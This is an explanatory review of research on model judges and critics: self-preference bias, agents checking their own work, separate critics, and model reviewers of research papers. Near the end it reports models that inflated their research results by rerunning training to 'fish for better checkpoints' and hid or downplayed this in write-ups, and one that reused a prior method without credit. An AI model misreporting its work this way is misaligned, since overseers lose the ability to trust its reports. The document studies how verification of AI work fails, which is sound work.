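If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the model's bias is +2. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing a good answer doesn't in itself raise the bias score. All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

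Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, it was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The judges must have been responding to something in the answers themselves, such as style or choice of content.

The effect can also be hard to see in scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them above 93.7 percent of the competing answers. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the model underrated its own answers.

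None of this shows that the judges were wrong, since the other seven judges are also models and the planned review by physicians is incomplete. A model that favors long, cautious answers will write them and then rank them highly, which is consistent even if a doctor would disagree. Models' preference for their own answers also seems to extend to related models. Judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes each judge's own answer. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle both images and text, nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models showed a preference.

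Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program could check, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. They turned unit tests for code and instructions such as "no commas" into yes-or-no criteria, and had 12 models judge one another's outputs. For each judge they calculated

Self-preference ratio = (false-pass rate on its own outputs) / (average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs)

A lenient judge still has a ratio of 1 if it is equally lenient with its own work and other models' work. On the code tests, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge despite favoring its own code, with 97 percent of its verdicts right. Its false-pass rate on other models' code was at most 5 percent, since a higher rate would make a ratio of 20 impossible. On the simpler instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.98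 to 1.47, and most of the differences from 1 could have been due to chance.

GPT-5 was one of the best programmers tested, so perhaps its few remaining bugs were hard for any judge to spot. To test this, the researchers sorted the outputs into four groups by how often all 12 judges misjudged them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. But the ratio for GPT-OSS-120B, a related model, fell from 6 to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains some of these results.

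Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for much of the evidence that models favor their own answers. A judge can wrongly prefer its own answer only when that answer is worse, which happens mostly on questions it doesn't understand well. On those questions, it might vote for a bad answer no matter who wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and had the judge vote again. On one set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers a 37.6 percent chance of winning on average. When another model had written the worse answer, the chance was only 4.9 points lower.

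Across 16 models and nine datasets, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. But neither Ansari and colleagues' main measure nor Pombal and colleagues' includes this comparison, so the judges' uncertainty may also explain some of what they found.

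When a judge model decides whether work is accepted, a false pass is equally bad whether the judge is biased toward its own answers or can't work out the right one. The cause matters more when choosing a replacement judge. Any other model would do if bias were the whole problem, but if the judge lacks the ability, its replacement has to be able to do the tasks that the graded model gets wrong.

### Ten agents that checked their own work

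In those studies, the judge read each answer once. Agents can also run programs, inspect files and fix the problems they find. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for ten agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs per task.

For each run, the researchers found the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, which they call a candidate. They replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official grader on the result. This told them whether the candidate was correct, which the agent never learned. They then compared the grade with the results of the agent's own first round of checks.

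In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. It wrote a full proof that the official grader would have failed. The agent compiled the file, got an error, worked out that it had applied one step in the wrong direction, and fixed it. The new version compiled and passed the grader.

Self-checking often goes less well. The agents checked 99.5 percent of their candidates, although nothing in their basic instructions told them to, but they caught only 61.4 percent of the wrong ones. When a check reported an error, the candidate was wrong 92.7 percent of the time. When a check found no error, the candidate was correct only 51.5 percent of the time.

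| Agent's model | Candidates correct | Wrong candidates caught | Correct candidates passed | Correct, given a pass | Caught errors repaired | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 92.6% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 88.9% | 42.2% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 87.4% | 43.9% | 25.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8% | 62.8% | 90.5% | 44.7% | 36.1% | 47.9% |
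| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 90.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.3% | 70.6% | 86.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 91.5% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 89.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 91.5% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| **Average** | **31.9%** | **61.4%** | **90.3%** | **51.5%** | **49.4%** | **57.3%** |

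The stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 missed half of its wrong candidates, while the small Qwen3.5-9B missed less than a third. This is probably because a weak model makes many errors that any test run would expose, while the errors a strong model still makes are the ones it is worst at detecting. But the strong models were much better at fixing the errors they found.

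The study counted even very weak checks, such as listing a directory to see whether the required file existed. If the file was there, the candidate passed. A bare statement that the work looked correct did not count. The study also included only checks made before the first repair. The 51.5 percent figure therefore applies to an agent's first clean check, and a thorough test suite might do much better.

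Three model judges marked where each candidate began and what the checks had shown. On 20 runs whose labels people had reviewed and corrected, the judges got all the labels right 77 to 87 percent of the time. One judge, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten agents studied, so it helped to label its own runs. Because the official grader decided which candidates were correct, labeling errors could make the figures less precise but are unlikely to reverse them.

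Luo and colleagues also tried to train models to check their own work better. A Qwen3.5 model produced a candidate, then a stronger model, GLM-5.2, took over to check and repair it. They then trained the Qwen model on the stronger model's part of the run. Final accuracy rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points across three model sizes. Training on complete runs by the stronger model helped less, with gains of 1.1 to 8.6 points, perhaps because those runs contained no examples of fixing the smaller model's mistakes.

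### What a pass is worth

The checks approve 90 percent of correct work and catch 61 percent of wrong work, but little more than half of the work they pass is correct, because most of the candidates were wrong to begin with.

Suppose 310 of 1,000 candidates are correct, slightly fewer than the average agent's 319. The checks pass 90 percent of the correct candidates, or 279, and 39 percent of the 690 wrong ones, or 269. Of the 548 candidates that pass, 51 percent are correct.

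In general, let b be the base rate (the share of work that is correct before any check), t the share of correct work that passes, and f the false-pass rate. Correct work that passes makes up b·t of the total, and wrong work that passes makes up (1 − b)·f. Therefore

P(correct | pass) = b·t / [b·t + (1 − b)·f]

This is Bayes' rule again, with a likelihood ratio t/f of 0.90/0.39, or about 2.3.

The formula also explains why answers GPT-5.5 passed were more likely to be correct than those Qwen3.5-9B passed, even though GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of its errors. GPT-5.5 passed about half of its wrong candidates, but 49 percent of its candidates were correct to begin with, so the formula gives 64 percent as the share of passed candidates that were correct. Qwen3.5-9B passed only 30 percent of its wrong candidates, but 88 percent of its candidates were wrong, so the formula gives 29 percent.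 Both results are close to what Luo and colleagues measured.

The reliability of a verifier's pass therefore changes from one job to another. If the same verifier passes 90 percent of correct work and 39 percent of incorrect work, a pass means a 90 percent chance of correctness when four in five pieces of work are correct, but only an 11 percent chance when one in 20 is. Checks look most convincing on easy tasks, where the work was probably right anyway. A developer who tests a verifier on routine work and then relies on it for hard research will greatly overestimate the chance that work it passes is correct.

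### Adding critics and adding tries

If a second critic with the same error rates must also approve the work, the benefit depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, correct work passes both with probability 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81, and wrong work with probability 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.15. Of the 1,000 candidates, 251 correct ones and 105 wrong ones pass both, so 71 percent of those that pass are correct. If the second critic makes exactly the same errors as the first, it approves the same 548 candidates, and 51 percent of them are correct, as before.

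Real critics fall somewhere between. If r is the correlation between their verdicts on wrong work, the chance that both approve it is

f² + r·f·(1 − f)

which is f² when r is 0 and f when r is 1. The same formula with t in place of f applies to correct work. With r at 0.5 for both, a double pass is worth 59 percent, so the second critic provides less than half of the improvement that independence would have. This is why self-grading costs more than the error rates alone would suggest. A worker's own approval followed by a fresh copy's approval looks like two checks, but if both misread the requirement in the same way, it is only one.

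Even an independent second critic has a price. One critic rejects 31 of the 310 correct candidates, while two reject 59.

Retries give wrong work more chances to pass. If a critic passes 10 percent of wrong work, and its errors are independent each time, a worker that submits wrong work ten times has about a 65 percent chance of getting it passed at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With three tries, the default limit on rounds in Anthropic's tool, the chance is 27 percent, and with the maximum of 20 it is 88 percent.

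Retries don't always make a pass less reliable. If every attempt at a problem has the same chance of being correct, a pass on the tenth try is as likely to be correct as a pass on the first, because the earlier failures don't affect it. Lu and colleagues use this to show that, with unlimited retries, accuracy approaches P(correct | pass), which they call the verifier's precision. In their experiments, estimates based on this result were close to the actual gains, and closer with ten attempts than with three.

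Their result assumes that the solver has some chance of being right. When there are tasks it can't do at all, retrying makes a pass less reliable. Suppose a solver always gets 50 tasks right and another 50 wrong, and the critic passes 90 percent of correct work and 10 percent of wrong work. After one try, 45 correct and 5 wrong results have passed, so 90 percent of the passed results are correct. If the solver retries rejected tasks, up to ten tries each, nearly all 50 correct results pass, but so do about 33 wrong ones, and only about 60 percent of the passed results are correct. The critic is as accurate as before, but most of the extra tries went to tasks the solver always gets wrong, where every pass is false.

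This assumes that the critic's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. If it always rejects a particular wrong answer, submitting that answer again achieves nothing. The worker may also improve between attempts, which is the purpose of sending work back. But a log that records only "passed" omits the number of earlier attempts, which a reader needs to judge the result.

### A separate critic against self-checking

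Zhang and colleagues measured how much a separate critic helps in practice. They ran seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, three times per task, with and without each design. The table gives the range of average accuracy gains from each design over the same models without it.

| When the check happens | Who checks | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) |
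|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start (2 designs) | Worker | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 |
| Reminders during the work (3 designs) | Worker | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 |
| Message when the worker tries to finish (8 designs) | Worker | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 |
| Review before acceptance (4 designs) | Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 |

The critic has a clear advantage on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the best self-checking design did about as well as the best critic (6.2 points against 6.6), but it raised the cost by about 50 percent over working without a check, while the critics raised it by at most 4 percent. In that self-checking design, the worker received a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had taken place. The message contained no hint about what was wrong, so the worker found whatever it fixed on its own.

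On 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, human raters compared the results without knowing which design had produced them. Work that a critic had reviewed beat unreviewed work by a net 13 to 24 percentage points. The net results for the three self-checking designs ranged from −3.2 to +2.7 points.

Results for individual models varied much more. Telling the worker to run and check its work before finishing raised Qwen3.8-Max's Terminal-Bench score by 12 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. The critics' effects ranged from −1.2 to +19.0 points. With so few tasks, one extra solved run moves a model's score by about a point, so small differences between designs mean little.

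The critic had several advantages besides being a different model. It began in a fresh context and saw the task and the worker's changes. It could run its own tests in the worker's live environment but was instructed not to alter the work. Its prompt told it to list the requirements, work out the expected answers independently, and accept nothing from reading alone. The prompt also warned against relying on a "proxy", meaning a check so weak that a wrong answer could pass it, and against making a "shared mistake", where the critic repeats the worker's error.

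No design used the worker's own model as the critic with the same fresh context, prompt and tools, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using a different model. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which is from the same family as two of the seven workers. If family mattered most, those two should have gained least. They gained more than the other five on Terminal-Bench, averaging 12.6 points against 5.7, but less on SWE-bench Verified, 2.6 against 6.5. Two Qwen workers are too few to settle the question, but these results give no reason to think that a critic from the same family is useless if it can run its own tests.

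Giving the critic more information didn't reliably help either. Two of the four designs also gave it the worker's full record of reasoning and commands. On Terminal-Bench, these added 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 for critics given only the task and the changes. On SWE-bench Verified, the same instructions produced both the best result, 6.6 points without the record, and the worst, 3.9 points with it. Critics without the record also did better on the visual tasks. A full record shows which checks the worker skipped, but it also contains the worker's justifications for its work. Reading it raised the critic's cost by 29 to 43 percent.

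Adding critics raised accuracy slightly on Terminal-Bench, from 62.7 percent with one critic to 64.4 with two and 65.8 with four. The critics were all copies of the same model in separate contexts, so their errors were probably correlated. Four successive rounds with one critic reached 66.1 percent but used more compute, because the worker had to resume after each objection.

These gains measure the quality of the finished work, not how reliable the critic's approval is. In the standard design, the worker revised its work after an objection, and the pipeline accepted the revision without another review. A critic can improve work this way if its objections are usually right and specific enough to act on, even when its verdicts are unreliable. A correct objection can also fail to improve the work. In one run, the critic correctly found that a program didn't clean up after canceled tasks, but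 the worker reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

Self-checking still helped in most cases. The reminders raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench while reducing the amount of text the workers generated. Asking workers to recheck their work before time ran short added 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, and raised costs by 13 to 20 percent. Given these gains, Zhang and colleagues' advice to avoid self-checking at completion seems too broad. In Luo and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 31.9 percent for the first candidates to 57.3 percent at the end without an outside critic. Self-checks are useful for finding errors because an agent is usually right when it reports one, but a check that finds no errors is only weak evidence that the work is correct.

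## How well model critics judge research

Luo and colleagues could measure how often their agents' self-checks were right because Terminal-Bench has an official grader for every task. New research results have no such grader. People who judge a paper also weigh several qualities, only some of which are visible in its text.

### What there is to judge

Take the report that claimed a gain of 2.8 points over the baseline on five seeds.

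| Quality | Question about the report | What its text can reveal | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the new method really beat the baseline? | Contradictions and arithmetic errors | Repeating the experiment |
| Support for claims | Did the runs produce these figures, and do they justify the conclusion? | A conclusion that goes beyond the reported figures | The logs and results files |
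| Soundness of method | Did the worker tune the baseline as carefully as its own method? | Flaws in the design as described | The code and the record of every run |
| Novelty | Has anyone tried this method before? | What the worker chose to say about earlier work | Knowledge of the literature |
| Importance | Would a gain of 2.8 points change what anyone does? | The worker's argument that it would | Knowledge of the field, and sometimes years of waiting |

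Most model critics of research do output-only review, meaning they judge a study from its write-up or final package, without the approved plan or the record of what the worker ran. A good reader can still find many faults this way, such as a comparison that gave one method more training than the other, but would not catch the invented five-seeds report. In an audit described in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the auditor detected faults more accurately when also given the files behind the manuscript.

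### Matching human decisions

Researchers usually test a model critic by comparing its scores or decisions with those that people gave the same papers, but people's decisions are an unreliable standard. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same submissions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. NeurIPS asks its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

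A critic that matched every human decision would pass every bad paper that people passed. If it caught an error they had missed, a test of agreement with their decisions would count that as a mistake. A critic could also predict many decisions from a paper's topic or polish without finding any errors.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these comparisons in detail. The researchers' system, The AI Scientist, produces whole machine-learning papers, and a critic called the Automated Reviewer grades them. The critic writes five reviews under NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as area chair and turns them into a decision. The researchers tested it on papers that people had submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The model's training data might have included the papers from 2017 to 2024 but could not have included those from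 2025. The figures for human reviewers come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 73% | 65% | 63% |
| Rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The Automated Reviewer did as well as human reviewers on balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight. But on the 2025 papers, it accepted half of those it should have rejected, while the human reviewers rejected half of those they should have accepted.

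That difference matters a great deal when a reviewer decides which papers pass. ICLR's main conference accepted 32 percent of submissions in 2025, or 320 in every 1,000. At the rates in the table, the Automated Reviewer would pass 266 of those 320 and 354 of the other 680, so only 43 percent of the papers it passed would be ones the conference accepted. A human reviewer with the error rates in the table would pass 154 of the 320 and 116 of the 680, so the figure would be 57 percent.

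This comparison is rough, because the human figures come from a different conference and the 52 percent has a margin of error of ten points. A stricter cutoff for the Automated Reviewer might also remove much of the gap. Both the Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers had a 65 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. This suggests that they rank papers about equally well and that the Automated Reviewer has a lower cutoff for acceptance.

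The leniency is hard to see in other summary figures. On the 2017–2024 papers, a program that rejected everything would have matched the Automated Reviewer's plain accuracy of 65 percent. The researchers also report that it beat people on F1, scoring 0.67 on the 2025 papers compared with 0.49 for people. But F1 doesn't count correct rejections. About 44 percent of the 2025 sample had been accepted, so a program that accepted every paper would have scored 0.61.

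The papers used to test the Automated Reviewer were all written by people. The researchers then used it to grade The AI Scientist's papers and found that scores rose as the underlying models improved. The rise may reflect real progress, but the test on human papers doesn't show that the scores are reliable for papers by agents. The AI Scientist's common failures include code that doesn't implement the proposed idea, which a reader can't see from the manuscript. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of the system in which four of seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numerical results.

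The researchers also picked three of the system's manuscripts from a larger set and sent them to an ICLR workshop that accepted about 70 percent of submissions. Human reviewers scored one of the three above the acceptance threshold. The researchers themselves concluded that none was good enough for the main conference.

### Papers whose experiments never ran

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared how model reviewers treat papers written by people and by models. Its current figures come from three 2026 models. For each of 100 ICLR submissions across ten machine-learning topics, an agent built on two DeepSeek models wrote a matching paper from the submission's keywords. Each reviewing system simulated three reviewers, an author reply and an area chair, and accepted papers with an average score of at least 6.

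The model reviewers did fairly well at predicting the conference's decisions on 50 accepted and 50 rejected human-written papers. GPT-5.5 was right 80 percent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66 percent. These papers were easier to judge than a real conference's submissions because the test left out borderline cases, using only rejected papers with official scores of 4 or below and accepted papers with scores of 6 or above.

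All three then favored the papers written by a model.

| Reviewer | Human papers accepted | Model-written papers accepted | Pairs in which the human paper scored higher | Pairs in which the model-written paper scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 56% | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 71% | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 71% | 29% | 43% |

The model-written papers reported experiments that were never run. Running them would have cost too much, so the agent predicted the results, and the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the size of the one in the matching human paper. The reviewers accepted between 56 and 71 percent of these papers. A human reading the same PDFs could not have known that the results were made up either, so the finding reflects the limits of output-only review more than a flaw in these particular models.

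The evidence that the reviewers were wrong to prefer these papers is weaker. The researchers took the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead and showed each pair to two people with graduate training in computer science, without saying who wrote which paper. They chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the model-written one in 10. Chance could produce a gap of that size, and pairs picked for their extreme scores don't show what people would think of a typical pair. Still, the result suggests that people don't share the models' strong preference in those cases.

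That preference may be partly for a style of writing. When a model rewrote 40 percent of the text in human-written papers but kept the reported results, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just below the threshold for acceptance. Clear prose is a merit, and human reviewers reward it too. But a worker that can gain a quarter of a point by rewriting has an easier way to pass than running a better experiment.

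Critics don't always reject a paper when they notice a problem. The model reviewers in Jiang, Feng and colleagues' *BadScientist* (2025) sometimes flagged integrity concerns and still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

### Finding faults that researchers planted

A more direct way to test whether a critic finds errors is to plant one, known as a seeded fault, and see whether the verdict changes. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did this with the work of research agents that search the web over many steps and write a report. A model introduced a particular kind of fault by editing one step of an agent's record or one passage of its report. Two people with graduate-level expertise then confirmed that the fault was present only in the edited version and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. This produced 472 pairs of original and edited versions.

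Each of 14 judges scored the two versions separately. A judge succeeded if it scored the original higher, and a tie counted as a failure. The table gives success rates for six of the judges.

| Judge | Faults in reasoning (140) | Faults in using tools (132) | Faults in the report (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
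| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

The highest figure in each column is the highest among all 14 judges. No judge was best at everything, and Claude Opus 4.7 did far better on faults in tool use than on faults in reasoning.

Qwen3-32B's zero on reasoning almost certainly comes from giving both versions the same score, because a judge that assigned scores at random on a fine scale would succeed about half the time. These figures therefore don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. A judge may even have noticed the fault and thought it too minor to lower the score. But in a pipeline with a pass mark, a tie means the faulty version passes whenever the original does.

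Some faults were much easier to catch than others. GPT-5.4 scored the original higher in 10 of the 11 pairs with a structural fault in tool use, but in only 37 percent of the pairs with a fault in how a step was grounded in the evidence. Grounding faults matter more to someone who wants to know whether a report's claims have support.

Judges did better when they scored only the step or passage that had been changed. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1 to 55.7 percent on reasoning and from 38.0 to 55.3 percent on report passages. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained even more, rising from 24.1 to 55.4 percent on reasoning and from 32.5 to 56.9 percent on report passages. But a developer doesn't know in advance where a fault is, so they would have to judge every step or passage, which costs more. Some faults also show up only in context, and judges were better at spotting shallow reflection, or a report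 that had drifted off topic, when they read the whole text.

Pipelines also use judges to pick the best of several drafts, which proved harder than scoring a pair. Judges scoring the original alongside four to seven faulty versions gave it the top score less often than they had scored it above a single faulty version in a pair, especially for long records of an agent's steps.

*Time to REFLECT* seeded faults in agents' records and web-research reports, so the rates may not apply to scientific papers. It tested models from May 2026 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test doesn't measure how often a judge reports faults in sound work.

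### Novelty and importance

Model critics have more trouble judging novelty and importance than technical quality, partly because a paper contains little of the evidence needed to judge them. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which off-the-shelf language models paid more attention than human experts to technical validity and less to novelty. They also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. The result for GPT-4o may not apply to newer models or to finished papers.

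Model critics can find research lacking in novelty. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Model reviewers that read only the papers rated them favorable or borderline for a workshop but gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody compared those ratings with human decisions, so they may be accurate, too harsh or too generous.

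Li and colleagues found a more specific weakness in how model reviewers judge importance. Some human-written papers kept getting low scores even after several rounds of revision, and most of these were about failures or risks, such as bias audits or studies of how to break a model's safeguards. ICLR's official reviewers had given them average scores from 4.5 to 6.5, and the conference had accepted several.

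To separate topic from quality, the researchers paired each paper about failures with one that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the papers about failures 0.475 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower. Human scores are noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain why all three models scored these papers lower.

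Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that model reviewers put too much weight on limitations the authors disclose. If so, a worker that writes "we ran only four seeds" may be marked down more than one that omits the number. A check that only looks for the phrase "five seeds" produces the same perverse result.

### Verdicts from people who knew the work

Kirgis and colleagues compared model reviews with the verdicts of people who had spent months on the same question. They took the research questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models can take on, and the other was about detecting when a tabular model's input data have shifted. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate compute budget. Researchers from the original studies then graded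 the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and their figures appear genuine. The team read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. A critic that traced each number to its source would have found little to object to.

The original authors objected to the reasoning. In the personas paper, the traits looked hand-picked and the training data were small, with little justification. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the original author called "a huge leap".

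Model reviewers had raised many of the same points. Each agent could send its draft to a subagent that was given only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form. This reviewer also called the traits hand-picked and pointed out that six failed statistics don't show there is nothing to find. It did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds of revision.

A critic that rejected every paper would have the same record. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one. The overlap between the reviewer's specific criticisms and the experts' is better evidence, since a critic that rejected everything would be unlikely to pick out the same faults.

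The model reviews listed the fatal problems but didn't rank them above the many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. When a review criticized the basis of a study, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, and the final papers were honest but still not worth publishing.

The agents also had access to three outside reviewing tools. One, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools and the subagent had criticized heavily. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, which compared agents' papers with their files, also warns against trusting this reviewer on its own. An agent that can consult several critics and choose which one to quote will look better supported with each critic added, even if every critic is fairly accurate.

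Only two papers and their authors were involved. The authors knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failures, and both original papers exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote misleading reports of their own research. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way to train a language model after its initial training. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15 percent after the researchers accounted for slower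 training and excluded out-of-scope improvements. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although its write-up implied that it had.

Fable 5 and Sol had both inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance variation in the scores. This can make a useless method look good. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average beat its true level by about 1.5 points. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its own reruns in its write-up.

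The write-ups also described the methods' mechanisms at length, although those mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a critic checking each sentence for accuracy could have passed most of them. People found these problems by checking the results and reading the models' own reasoning. A model critic with the same records might have found them too, but Owen and Bye don't report testing one.

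GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention the earlier method. A critic that knew the literature might have caught this problem from the text, without seeing any logs.

### Where model reviewers help

Model reviewers have been most useful when someone acts on their criticisms instead of relying on their verdict. In the personas project, the first review of the agent's draft gave it 3 out of 10 and called for stronger experiments, which the agent then ran. A later comparison with a rival method on the same training budget overturned the paper's main claim. The original author independently made the same point about equal capacity when grading the final version. The paper still failed, but it no longer claimed an advantage that the evidence contradicted.

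Li and colleagues cite a randomized study of 20,000 reviews for ICLR 2025 in which feedback from a language model made reviews clearer and easier for authors to act on, while the reviewers remained responsible for their judgments. A clearer review may still miss an error, though. Conferences are also trying model-written reviews on a larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pilot at the AI conference AAAI-26.

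In Li and colleagues' own simulation, a model revised low-scoring papers using the model reviews, and all three reviewers then scored them higher. GPT-5.5's average score for the human papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29. To check whether the papers had improved, the researchers took 22 of them and collected the complaints from the first reviews that were missing from the reviews of the revised versions. They set aside 56 that no change to the text could fix, such as requests for another baseline. People then compared the two versions of each paper and found that the revision had dealt with 81 of the remaining 174 complaints. The other 93 had disappeared from the reviews even though the revision had not dealt with them.

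Those 81 repairs are a real gain, and the researchers suggest that such reviews could help people who are new to research. But the other 93 complaints disappeared from the reviews even though nobody had fixed the problems, and so did the 56 that the revision could not have fixed. A reviewer that reads a revised paper afresh may raise different points the second time, so a pipeline that counts each missing complaint as a repair will record progress that hasn't happened. Checking the revision against a list of the original complaints would avoid this.

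## Checking the evidence instead of the write-up

Most of the reviewers in those studies read only the paper. A better model would catch more of the faults visible in the paper, but no model can recover a fact the paper leaves out. A critic that also gets the plan, the code and the logs can check more.

### Two identical packages

Waks and Glocker (2026) argue in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* that nobody can find certain faults from the output alone. In their example, two workers on different studies hand in identical packages of report, code and results, with the same file missing. The approved plan for the first study required that file, but the plan for the second made it optional, so only the second study is acceptable.

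A verifier that sees only the package gets the same input for both studies. If it follows a fixed rule, it gives the same verdict on both and is wrong about one. If it approves with probability q, its chance of wrongly passing the first study is q and its chance of wrongly rejecting the second is 1 − q. These always add up to 1, so the verifier does no better than a coin toss. It can decline to decide, which may well be right, but then someone else has to look at the plan.

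The argument applies only to faults that depend on the plan. If a report claims that a method works in every hospital but the package has data from only one, a careful reader can object without knowing the approved plan.

Waks and Glocker also ran a small test. They wrote eight study packages and made a copy of each with one seeded fault. They gave 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the 16 packages one at a time, without the approved plans. Each model had to label each package defective or clean, or answer that it couldn't tell.

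| Seeded fault | Judges that flagged it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| The approved and compiled versions of the study have different digital fingerprints | 18 |
| The compared methods got unequal seeds, training budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| The report claims results hold elsewhere but has only internal evidence | 17 |
| The list of files for rebuilding the study is incomplete | 17 |
| The executed work differs materially from the approved work | 16 |
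| A file's fingerprint differs from the recorded one | 16 |
| Nothing states how the data were split and grouped | 2 |
| A required metrics file is missing | 1 |

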